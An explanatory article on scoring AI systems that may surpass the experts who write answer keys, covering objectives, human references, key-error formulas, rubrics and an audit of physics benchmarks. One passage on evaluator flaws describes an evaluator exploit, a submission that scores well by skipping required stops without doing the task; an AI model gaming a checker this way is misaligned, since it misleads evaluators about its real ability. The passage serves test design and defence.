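# Measuring superhuman performance in AI evaluations without expert answer keys

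## Answer keys, objectives and what counts as superhuman

Researchers usually use benchmarks to measure what an AI system can do. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) describes a benchmark as a curated set of questions with their answers. Benchmarks exist for mathematics, the natural sciences, everyday reasoning and programming. In most of them, people, often experts in the subject, wrote the answers in advance. These reference answers form the answer key, and a system's score is the share of questions on which its answer matches the key.

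Scoring answers against a key works as long as the people who write the key are better at the task than the systems. Once a system overtakes them, some of its answers will differ from the key because they are better, and these will be marked wrong. Measuring superhuman performance means scoring such a system correctly. The usual way is to compute or measure something from the result itself, such as how fast a program runs or how much light a lens transmits, instead of comparing answers with an expert's. Such a quantity is called an objective, and it gives a score even when nobody knows the best possible result.

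### Three uses of human work in a test

Suppose a delivery van must visit a fixed list of stops and return to its depot. An experienced dispatcher plans a route of 1,050 km. The shortest possible route is 1,000 km, but the people who set the test do not know this.

Evaluators could make the dispatcher's route the answer key and give credit only to a system that produces the same route. Or they could score every route by dividing the dispatcher's 1,050 km by its length. The dispatcher's route then serves as a human reference, which is an expert's solution scored in the same way as everyone else's and kept for comparison.

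| Route submitted | Score against the answer key | Score by length |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 km | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1,050 km (the dispatcher's) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1,020 km | 0 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 km (the shortest possible) | 0 | 1.05 |

The human work is the same in both tests, but a system that improves from 1,050 km to 1,000 km drops from full marks to zero on the first and gains five per cent on the second.

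*DeepFact* (2026), a paper on checking the facts in long AI-written research reports, gives the scoring rule behind an answer key. For N questions, the score is (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢʰ], where ŷᵢ is the system's answer to question i, yᵢʰ is the human's answer, and the bracket counts as 1 when they agree and 0 when they do not. The formula does not include the true answer, so it measures correctness only if the human answers are accurate and complete. The dispatcher's route is not accurate, because a shorter one exists, and it is not complete, because a different route of exactly 1,050 km would be just as good but would score 0.

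*AppSci-Bench (2026)*, which tests whether language models can build AI agents, uses human attempts as a reference. Two people who had not written the tasks attempted each one, and the same evaluation procedure scored their work and the AI's. The paper calls each human attempt a point of comparison and explicitly not a gold solution. The AI scored below the better of the two people on most tasks, but a stronger AI could have outscored both because neither person's work defined the right answer.

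People can also judge answers without a key written in advance, which suits tasks with many good solutions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes how the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Judging becomes unreliable when the judges can no longer follow what they are marking. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines grandmasters grading the moves of chess programs. In 1970 their grades would have ranked the programs correctly. By the late 1990s the moves that grandmasters favoured were not always the ones that won games. About ten years later every program was stronger than the best players, and the grades would have been useless.

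So humans set the standard of correctness when they write the answer key or act as judges, but not when they serve as a reference. Manheim's medical example shows how the choice of standard can change the result. Suppose a system detects a cancer on a scan in which no doctor can see one. The detection counts as a false alarm when scored against doctors' labels, but it may prove correct if someone checks the patient's health a year later.

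Some tests use the same group of people for both the answer key and the human score. SQuAD1.1, a reading test from 2016, collected at least three answers per question from paid online workers. According to Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, its makers took one worker's answer as the human performance and the other workers' answers as the key. The human score is thus a rate of agreement between workers, and the best systems beat it by 8.3 percentage points. This shows that the systems matched the workers' answers more often than another worker did, which is only weak evidence that they read better than people.

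### Checking a result and finding one

An objective can score results that the person who wrote the test could not produce, because checking a result can take much less skill and effort than finding it. In the delivery test, whoever set the test need not be able to find the 1,000 km route. A short program can confirm that a route visits every stop and add up the distances, just as reliably for a route that no dispatcher would have thought of. This program is an evaluator. Other tests use a simulator or a laboratory instrument as the evaluator.

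Comparing two solutions can take far less computation than proving that one is optimal. In 2025 a team of mathematicians finished computing the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives its duration as 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days, and puts the number of possible tours at roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University found a good tour within an hour of receiving the table of walking times, and by the next day he had one that was 13,813 seconds shorter, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. A computer can tell which of those two tours is shorter by adding up 81,998 numbers for each. Proving that no tour could beat the second one took about two more months, and the whole project used some 44 years of processor time.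 The proof matters for knowing how much improvement is left, but not for ranking routes.

Computer scientists call the general question P versus NP: if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem, can it also quickly find one? Most researchers think the answer is no for some problems, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971, as Maier (2026) recounts in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. The question was still publicly open on 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) wrote about it in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. Test designers can proceed without a proof because there are many tasks on which answers are easy to check in practice.

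On many other tasks, checking an answer is as hard as producing one, or harder. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, compares a sudoku, which takes a while to solve and moments to check, with the sum of two 900-digit numbers, where checking means doing the addition again. A new diet is much harder to check than to produce, because anyone can invent one in a sentence but it takes years to find out whether it does people good. Similarly, *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) points out that writing a program may be fairly easy, while showing that it has no security holes can require a full audit or a formal proof.

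The difficulty of finding an answer also depends on how many answers are acceptable. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) considers a solver who has only a checker to work with. If only one string is correct, the solver has to submit strings one at a time until the checker accepts one. If one string in a thousand is acceptable, random guessing takes about a thousand tries on average, and if half of them are, it takes two. When many answers are acceptable, finding one can be easier than checking, because the solver needs only one good answer while the checker must separate good answers from nearly good ones.

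*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some direct evidence on how well language models check their own work. Three models wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems, and each then marked its own solutions step by step. On nearly all the problems, the share of steps that a model judged accurately was higher than the share it had got right. The comparison slightly favours checking, because a model that got few steps right could still score highly at marking by rejecting every step. Human annotators decided which steps were right, so the result covers only mathematics that people can follow.

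Wei observes that an answer key makes checking easier. Someone solves the problem beforehand, and anyone can then compare answers with that solution in seconds. But the comparison can be no better than the solution.

### How high a score can go

No system can score more than 1.05 on the delivery test, because no route is shorter than 1,000 km. A test's ceiling is the highest score it can award, and a task's optimum is the best possible result. The ceiling is at the optimum when routes are scored by length, but at the dispatcher's route when that route is the answer key. This is why Epoch AI recommends optimisation problems for testing strong systems. Even if there is a human baseline, the test still works after a system reaches it.

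A score of 1.05 is the best possible here, although the score alone shows only a narrow win over the dispatcher. Where the optimum is unknown, a mathematician may still be able to prove a bound, which is a limit no result can pass, such as that every route through these stops is at least 980 km long. Headroom is the distance from the best result so far to the optimum, or to the bound if only a bound is available. If the best route so far were 1,020 km, the headroom would be 20 km measured to the optimum of 1,000 km and 40 km measured to the bound. Once several systems have found the 1,000 km route, the test is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates them, however much they differ in ability.

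An evaluator can also have flaws. If it adds up distances but does not check that the van visits every stop, a route that skips the remote villages will score better than the true optimum. A submission that scores well through such a flaw, without doing the task, is an evaluator exploit. When systems submit a route-planning program instead of a single route, testers run the program on held-out cases, which are lists of stops the system could not see while it was working, so that a program tailored to one town gains no advantage.

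### What a claim of superhuman performance has to specify

A result is superhuman if it beats the best available human result on the same task and the claim specifies who the humans were and the conditions under which they worked. Many writers use the word more loosely, and Kearns notes that language models count as superhuman on many benchmarks for exceeding average human accuracy. Manheim reserves the word for systems far better than the top humans. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a graded scale. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) restates its steps as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, followed by a superhuman level at which a system outperforms all humans. The chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins,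 are at the top of the scale in their own fields. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes such systems from superintelligence, which would have to be superhuman at virtually everything people do.

Whether a system counts as superhuman can depend on which people it is compared with. IBM's Deep Blue had to beat Garry Kasparov at chess, whereas the language systems that scored above the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tasks, mostly had to beat online workers. Declerck and colleagues found that those workers earned $3.60 an hour on one task, and that the human score on another came from 100 questions, 3 per cent of the number the systems had to answer.

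The size of the human sample also matters, because the best of two hundred dispatchers will probably beat the best of two. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note that it is difficult to put an error margin on a sample's maximum, and they plan to report the percentage of people a system outperforms. They would draw those people from the general population of adults with at least a secondary education. This is a sensible way to measure general ability, but it is a poor test of superhuman skill at a trade such as dispatching, because the sample might include no dispatchers.

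The conditions people work under can greatly affect how many models outperform them. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 AI models the same 960 questions about pictures. People who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question answered 66.9 per cent correctly, and 13 of the models beat them. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked answered 81.0 per cent correctly, and only 6 models beat them. Even the higher score is not the human maximum, because participants could not zoom in on details.

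On longer tasks, whether a system outperforms people can depend on how long they work. In *PaperBench* (2025), where the task is to reproduce published AI research, OpenAI's o1 model led eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning during the early hours, but the people overtook it after 24 hours. A comparison at ten hours would have favored the model. The tools available to people also matter. Participants in *AppSci-Bench* could use an AI coding assistant, so outperforming them is a higher bar than outperforming people working without AI.

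Finally, a claim can concern quality, speed or cost. A program that finds the dispatcher's own 1,050 km route in one second is much faster than the dispatcher, but its route is no better. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a set of predictions about AI development, defines a "superhuman coder" by speed and cost. Under this definition, a company could use 5 per cent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The code need not be better than that engineer's. Burnell and colleagues also measure speed separately from correctness, partly because speed depends on hardware.

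Published reports often omit human scores or details of how people were tested. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about pictures. Of these, 52 gave no human score, more than a quarter gave one without the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of participants, the statistical uncertainty of their scores and any important difference between the human and AI versions of the test.

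## Why an answer key limits the score a better system can get

Suppose an expert writes the answer key for a multiple-choice test and gets one question in ten wrong. A system that answers every question correctly will be marked wrong on those questions and score 90 per cent. Learning more about the subject would not raise its score.

A short formula gives the score of any other system. Let e be the share of questions on which the key is wrong, a the share that the system truly gets right, and c the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. Assume for now that errors are independent, so that the system is no more likely to go wrong where the key is wrong than anywhere else. On a share a(1 − e) of the questions, the system and the key are both right and therefore match. On a share (1 − a)e they are both wrong, and a fraction c of those answers match anyway. The measured score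 is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)ec.

If each question has four options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, c is 1/3. For e = 0.10, the scores are as follows.

| Who takes the test | Truly right | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect system | 100% | 90% |
| Another expert, as good as the one who wrote the key | 90% | 81% |
| A copy of the expert who wrote the key | 90% | 100% |

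The formula does not apply to the copy, because the copy makes the same errors as the key. It agrees with the key on every question, so it gets full marks.

Each extra point of true accuracy raises the score by 1 − e(1 + c) points, or about 0.87 in this example. More accurate systems therefore score higher as long as e is below 1/(1 + c). With c at 1/3, the ranking reverses only if the key is wrong on more than three-quarters of the questions. Even if all wrong answers coincided (c = 1), the key would have to be wrong on more than half. A key with independent errors can still rank systems, but a system that answers every question correctly scores only 90% here.

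*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the same relation in a more general form, r = sθ + α(1 − θ). θ is the system's true accuracy, r is the share of its answers that people mark correct, s is the chance that they accept a right answer, and α is the chance that they accept a wrong one. In the example, s is 0.90 and α is 0.033. Solving for θ gives (r − α)/(s − α), so a system that scores 85 per cent is truly right about 94 per cent of the time. Anyone who took the 85 at face value would rank the system below an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time. The correction works only if testers can estimate s and α independently, for instance from a sample of questions they have checked much more carefully.

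An error in the answer key also affects every system at once, so two systems that give the same answer gain or lose the point together. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), which tests how well language models handle the time and memory that programs need, found that treating each system as if it had its own set of wrong labels overstated the random variation in the gap between two systems by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. A gap of a few points can therefore still be meaningful when 16 per cent of the key is wrong.

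### Systems that repeat the key's mistakes

A perfect system can rank below an imperfect one that shares some of the key's errors. In an example with the key's error rate e still at 0.10, the imperfect system is right on 95 per cent of the questions where the key is correct. Where the key is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer half the time and the right answer the other half. It is therefore right on 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 90.5 per cent of all questions. Its score is also 90.5 per cent, because it gains as many points from repeating the key's errors as it loses from right answers that are marked wrong. The perfect system scores only 90 per cent, because it loses the point on every question where the key is wrong.

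More generally, suppose a share e of the key's answers are wrong. A system that is right on a share p of the correctly keyed questions and repeats a share q of the key's mistakes outscores a perfect system whenever q is greater than (1 − e)(1 − p)/e. With e = 0.1, the threshold is 45 per cent for p = 0.95 and 9 per cent for p = 0.99. As systems improve, they can outscore a perfect system while repeating fewer of the key's mistakes, because they lose fewer points on the correctly keyed questions.

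Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect reference standard. They normally count any disagreement as an error by the new test, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, this commonly makes the new test's accuracy look too low when its errors are independent of the reference's, and too high when the two sets of errors are strongly correlated. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons between two tests and found that the estimated difference in their sensitivity and specificity was badly wrong only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. That condition would also hold in a comparison between a system that imitates the people who wrote the key and one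 that learned the subject another way.

Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Neither result shows how often a model repeats a human expert's mistake, but both are a concern for any key that a model helped to write or check. A high c does little harm by itself, since raising it from 1/3 to 0.87 lifts the other expert's score only from 81.3 to 81.9 per cent. The reversal happens when errors fall on the same questions.

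Correcting errors in an answer key changes the ranking of models much more on some tests than on others. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that correcting the labels of the image tests ImageNet and CIFAR-10 left the ranking unchanged. The paper nevertheless warns that one image classifier, NASNet, may score higher than another, ResNet-18, on the original labels but lower on corrected ones. For a test where AI agents turn questions into database queries, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after correction.

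### Reference texts and rubrics

A translation or a report has no single right wording, so many tests score it by its similarity to a reference text written by a person. One common measure for translations, chrF, counts the short runs of characters that the two texts share. Only a copy of the reference gets full marks, so a better translation in different words scores lower.

Human references used to be good enough that this limit didn't matter much. WMT, a yearly comparison of translation systems, has annotators mark errors in the human reference as well as in the systems' output. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found from these annotations that the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Between 19 and 87 per cent of the reference segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair.

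Kim and colleagues also planted errors in references to see how the rankings of nine translation systems would change. Replacing names with other names reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs of systems under chrF, and one to three pairs under the two strongest measures, which were trained on human quality ratings. Five of the seven kinds of planted error reversed two pairs at most. Wrong names made up only 3 to 15 per cent of reference errors in the three data sets that count them separately, so errors in real references probably change rankings less than in the worst of these results.

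Kim and colleagues then looked at naturally occurring errors by scoring one human English-to-German translation against another. They kept only segments where the scored translation had no marked error. The correlation between chrF and human ratings was 0.14 where the reference was sound and −0.16 where it was flawed. Both correlations are weak and come from a single translation, and they treat them only as support for the experiment with planted errors.

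People who judge translations against a reference can be misled in the same way. In 2019, WMT's judges compared German-to-English translations with a reference, and a different human translation represented human performance. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) suggests that this translation may have lost marks for differing from the reference, which could have helped the best system appear to match people. The other expert in the table above loses points for the same reason, so testers who overlook this effect will set the human standard too low.

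A rubric replaces the reference text with a list of criteria, each worth some points. Different answers can then score well, but only for merits that the rubric's author thought of. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas, so the totals update when someone changes a figure. Another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers. If the rubric requires only a column with the right totals, both attempts get full marks, although the one with formulas is more useful. The paper calls such a rubric incomplete, and it calls a criterion unfair if answers that do what the task asked still fail it.

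To fix this, they compare attempts by several AI systems and revise the rubric where the attempts reveal a gap. AI reviewers checked 19 such revisions and found that the reference solution was wrong in 11 cases. The method singled out tasks on which systems disagreed with the rubric, so this figure is not an error rate for the whole test. The reviewers also judged that four revisions had made the rubric worse, and the paper describes revisions that allowed a mistake all three systems had made.

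A rubric derived from one good answer can also demand steps that only that answer needs. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating rubrics automatically, tries to prevent this by instructing the model that writes the criteria to leave out anything that matters only in one particular derivation. This instruction can make a rubric fairer, but it cannot add a criterion for a quality nobody foresaw. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that rubrics for creative work will unavoidably miss such qualities, because a rubric fixes its dimensions in advance and a piece of writing may be good in some other way.

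Rubric weights can be wrong too. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more points for criteria that a panel rated less essential. The panel consisted of expert personas simulated by a language model, so the result shows that experts and a model disagreed about what was essential, and the experts may have been right.

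Evaluators can check whether a rubric gives excellent work high scores by scoring work already known to be excellent. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of research ideas scored by a language model, did this when systems' scores seemed to stop in the sixes. Real, highly cited hypotheses, rewritten in the test's format, averaged only 4.78. Much of the apparent limit therefore came from the scoring, and the test's designers rewrote the rubric.

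*FrontierScience* (2026) contains questions with exact answers and research tasks graded on ten-point rubrics. Its designers expect the research tasks to have a lower noise ceiling, meaning that even a perfect system would lose more points to scoring errors there. A research task counts as solved at seven points, so an unusual solution can miss a few criteria and still pass, but an outstanding solution counts for no more than an adequate one.

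### Keys that are better than any one expert

An answer key caps a system's score at 1 − e, the accuracy of the key. This cap can be higher than a human expert's score, because a key can be more accurate than anyone who might take the test.

The surest way to get a correct answer key is to build the problem from its solution. Someone who multiplies two large prime numbers and asks for the factors knows the answer without being able to factor the product. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) used this approach with pictures. A program drew 20 to 40 coloured shapes and recorded how many there were of each kind. Ten online workers then named the most common colour or shape. They were right 84 per cent of the time on colours and 54 per cent on shapes, whereas the key was always right.

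A panel can also be more accurate than its members. If five experts are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 99.1 per cent. The gain shrinks or disappears if the experts tend to make the same mistakes. In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it. A panel of human experts who all learned from the same textbook could fail in the same way.

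GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, shows that a key written by specialists can be much more accurate than other specialists' answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field agreed with the key on 65 per cent of questions, or 74 per cent after discounting errors they recognised themselves. The best model at the time scored 39 per cent. Models passed the experts within roughly a year, and an independent audit found the large majority of questions in one subset valid. The key could therefore still measure systems that were already better than the experts who had taken the test.

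Later knowledge can also improve a key, as in Manheim's example of a cancer that becomes visible only a year after the scan. Such evidence can be wrong too. A biopsy can reveal a tumour that nobody saw on the scan, but *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that it can miss one if the sample comes from the wrong place.

Even with a flawless answer key, no system can score above 100 per cent. Manheim points out that people and AI systems both get perfect scores on some of the hardest mathematics and programming contests, so these scores can't distinguish a system that is just good enough from one that is far better. Harder questions would separate the two only until both could answer those as well.

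### Claiming superhuman accuracy when the truth is unknown

In many tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, every label comes from people and nobody can look up the correct answer. Xu, Walder and Xu worked out when one can still show that a system is more accurate than the people who labelled the data. Their method compares the highest accuracy the labellers could have with the lowest the system could have.

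The limit on human accuracy comes from how often people agree. Two annotators who are both right must give the same label, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If each annotator is no less likely to be right on items that another gets right, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their individual accuracies. The annotators' average accuracy therefore cannot exceed the square root of their average agreement. For example, if they agree on 81 per cent of items, they are right on at most 90 per cent on average.

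The system's score against the human labels is a lower limit on its true accuracy if, where the label is wrong, the system gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the wrong label. Where the label is right, matching it means being right, so the score and the true accuracy can differ only because of wrong labels.

The system that repeated half of the key's mistakes only just meets the condition, so its score and its true accuracy were both 90.5 per cent. The perfect system meets it easily, and its score of 90 is ten points too low. Both scores are valid lower limits on accuracy, but they rank the worse system higher. The method can therefore support a claim that a system is more accurate than the annotators, but it cannot show which of two systems is better.

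Xu and colleagues applied the method to published results. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the annotators' accuracy was at most 87.9 per cent by the main estimate and 90.4 per cent by a more cautious one. The system SemBERT scored 91.9 per cent. With 10,000 test items, the method gave 99.99 per cent confidence that SemBERT was more accurate than the average annotator. On a sentiment test with 1,821 items, the best system scored 97.1 per cent and the annotators' accuracy was at most 93.9 per cent, but the confidence was only 62 per cent. On a version with five grades of sentiment, the best system scored below the upper limit for annotators, and the method could not establish which was more accurate.

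The claim covers only the average annotator, who may be an online worker paid by the item, and it depends on assumptions that testers usually cannot check. In the experiments with shapes, where the truth was known, the weaker of two systems narrowly met the condition, as it was right on 57.9 per cent of the items where the human labels were wrong. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of answers known to be correct, wherever possible, to check the assumptions.

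Specialists can also help when they do not know the right answer. A heart specialist may be unable to identify a rare disease but still be sure that it is not a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates accuracy from labels that each rule out one option. Suppose each question has four options and the specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer will match the excluded option about a third of the time, so a system that picks the excluded option on 5 per cent of all questions is wrong on about 15 per cent. A perfect system would never pick an excluded option and would get full marks, if specialists never exclude the right answer.

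### Whether better experts would solve the problem

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that what is mainly lacking is people who can write hard enough questions. Once systems can answer the easy questions, only the hardest ones reveal differences between them. Few experts can write those, so its proposed remedy is to find and pay the people who can.

Esposito and Zhang model a score as the system's true quality plus a systematic bias and random noise. The noise shrinks as the test's validity grows. A question adds most to validity when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current systems, and less if it has leaked into training data. Difficulty depends on the skill of the question's author, and the cost of writing a question rises ever more steeply with difficulty. Keeping a test useful therefore becomes more expensive as systems improve. A private company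 gains only part of the benefit of a good test, so it spends too little on it. Esposito and Zhang recommend public funding, keeping live questions secret and making procedures public.

The evidence is pay data from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, most of whom earned more per hour from this work than in their main job. After controlling for field, credentials and experience, this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The data support the claim that such experts are scarce, but they are not evidence that better-paid experts write more accurate keys.

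Other work does suggest that more skill and effort produce better keys. Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations*, had translators prepare especially careful references and confirmed that they were clearly better than standard ones. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) found that better references made automatic scoring more reliable, as did combining several references. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert corrections to one 50-question test raised a system's average score from 53.5 to 85.2 per cent. Many of the missing points were due to errors in the test that better experts fixed. But the corrected test left little room to measure further improvement, since another system solved 98 per cent of the questions in at least one of four attempts.

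An answer key is most likely to be wrong on the hardest questions. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that experts may disagree about the answers to such questions and need to deliberate. Suppose every strong system can answer 80 of a test's 100 questions, and the key is wrong on 4 of the other 20. The error rate is 4 per cent for the whole test but 20 per cent for the questions that still separate strong systems. A perfect system scores 96. A rival scores 97 if it gets 15 of the 16 hard questions with correct keys right and gives the key's wrong answer on two of the other four. Adding more hard questions would make the problem worse unless their answers were more reliable.

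The model also sets no upper limit on the skill of the people who write questions. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a limit, beyond which people could no longer reliably write questions that challenge the best systems, check the answers, or tell a hard question from a badly posed one. As evidence that this limit is near, the paper cites how quickly systems master new mathematics tests. Systems took about three years to pass 90 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, whereas Grok-3 scored 93.3 per cent on the problems of AIME 2025, a much harder school competition, as soon as they came out. This shows that systems now master tests faster, but not that the best mathematicians can no longer write questions that challenge these systems.

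A question's difficulty also does not always depend on its author's skill, contrary to the model's assumption. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes to create a factoring problem that no human could solve by hand. For optimisation tasks, such as Epoch AI's examples of training other AI models and speeding up numerical programs, the author does not even need to know the answer.

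## What audits of answer keys have found

Until recently, leading AI models scored poorly on the hardest physics benchmarks. In September 2026, a team led from Yale University published *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, which examines how much of those low scores came from the models' own mistakes. Physicists reviewed the apparent failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on six benchmarks and traced most of them to errors in the tests.

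Three of the benchmarks consist of exercise and exam problems: UGPhysics at undergraduate level, PHYBench up to Physics Olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics. Experts wrote original questions for the other three: the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of 2,500 difficult academic questions; CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory; and CritPt, whose problems resemble small research projects.

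The reviewers recorded a model error if the question and its key were sound and the model's answer was wrong. They recorded a grader error if the grader, the program that compares answers with the key, rejected a correct answer. They recorded a benchmark error if the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or if the key was wrong. On four of the benchmarks, they reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed.

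| Benchmark | Questions | Accepted by the grader | Grader errors | Benchmark errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 | 78 | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 44 | 40 | 13 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 | 48 | 26 | 0 |
| HLE, physics | 202 | 104 | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Model errors did not cause 148 of the 152 failures on the first three sets, or 90 of the 98 on HLE's physics questions. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists checked every question they covered, including those the model had passed. They found benchmark errors in 30 of 50 CMT questions and in 21 of the 56 CritPt problems they had the expertise to review. They repaired 48 of these 51 and dropped the other three.

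After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent on HLE's physics questions and from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent on CMT-Benchmark. It scored 87.5 per cent on the 54 CritPt problems that remained, compared with its published score of 32.3 per cent on 70 problems.

One of the wrong keys is easy to check. An HLE question describes four stars as seen by two observers in different frames of reference and asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ is the angle that the second observer sees between stars 1 and 4. The key gives −√2, but the ratio cannot be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2, or about 0.59, and was marked wrong. The reviewer found that the question's author had derived the correct expression but made an arithmetic error at the end.

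### Grading software and wrong keys

Better software can fix grader errors. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P that support a fourth. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the key gives √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 produces the second, but PHYBench's grader compares how formulas are written, so it gave the answer no credit.

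Such a grader can also distort comparisons between models. Before the audit, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5 per cent on PHYBench and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5 per cent. With a new grader and the defective questions removed, both scored about 90 per cent. Much of Gemini's lead probably came from writing its formulas in a form closer to the answer key's.

The table shows that, with the keys unchanged, a perfect grader would have raised the number of accepted answers from 44 to 84 on PHYBench and from 26 to 74 on PRISM-Physics, but only from 104 to 108 on HLE's physics questions. A system that made no mistakes would score only 57 per cent on the HLE questions if it never matched the key on the 86 defective ones. GPT-5.6-Sol came close to that limit, scoring 51 per cent with up to five attempts per question.

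Fixing a wrong key or an ambiguous question requires someone who knows the subject. One CritPt problem asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic system but does not specify which of two common conventions to use for the strength of the magnetic interactions, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. A specialist fixed the problem by writing out the missing formula, but a program that compares answers could not have detected the omission.

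According to Epoch AI, more than 50 active physics researchers created CritPt, and each problem received over 40 hours of expert review on average. But the audit found defects in more than a third of the problems it covered.

### How far to trust the corrected scores

Reviewing only the answers marked wrong can make a system look better than it is. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on 10 of them. A system gets 85 of the other 90 right. On the 10 with wrong keys, it answers five correctly, gives the key's wrong answer on three and gives a different wrong answer on two. It has answered 90 questions correctly, but it scores 88. Reviewing only the answers marked wrong would raise the score to 93, because the five correct answers would be credited while the three wrong answers that match the key would still count as correct.

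Experts who review the system's 12 apparent failures will find that the key is wrong on seven of them. If they correct the key, the system gains five points and scores 93. If they drop the seven questions instead, it scores 88 out of 93, or 95 per cent. Both scores are too high, because the experts did not review the three questions on which the system and the key gave the same wrong answer.

The physics reviewers dropped defective questions from the four benchmarks in the table. On HLE, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3 per cent on the original 202 questions to 78.7 per cent on the 116 that remained. Dropping questions could account for the entire rise, because the original score amounts to about 95 right answers, and 95 out of 116 would be 82 per cent. The higher score may still be fair, since a defective question measures nothing, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports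 that the model had often solved the dropped questions correctly. But the reviewers did not look for defective questions among those the model had been marked right on.

CMT-Benchmark provides better evidence. Specialists checked all 50 questions and kept 49, and the same grader scored the answers before and after, yet the score still rose by 26 points. But the two scores do not cover quite the same test. In one multiple-choice question about a magnet, the original key was (a) and (c), and the model chose (a) and (b). A specialist added the missing assumptions and changed the key to (a), (b) and (c). The model then chose all three, gaining a point on a clearer question than the one it had failed.

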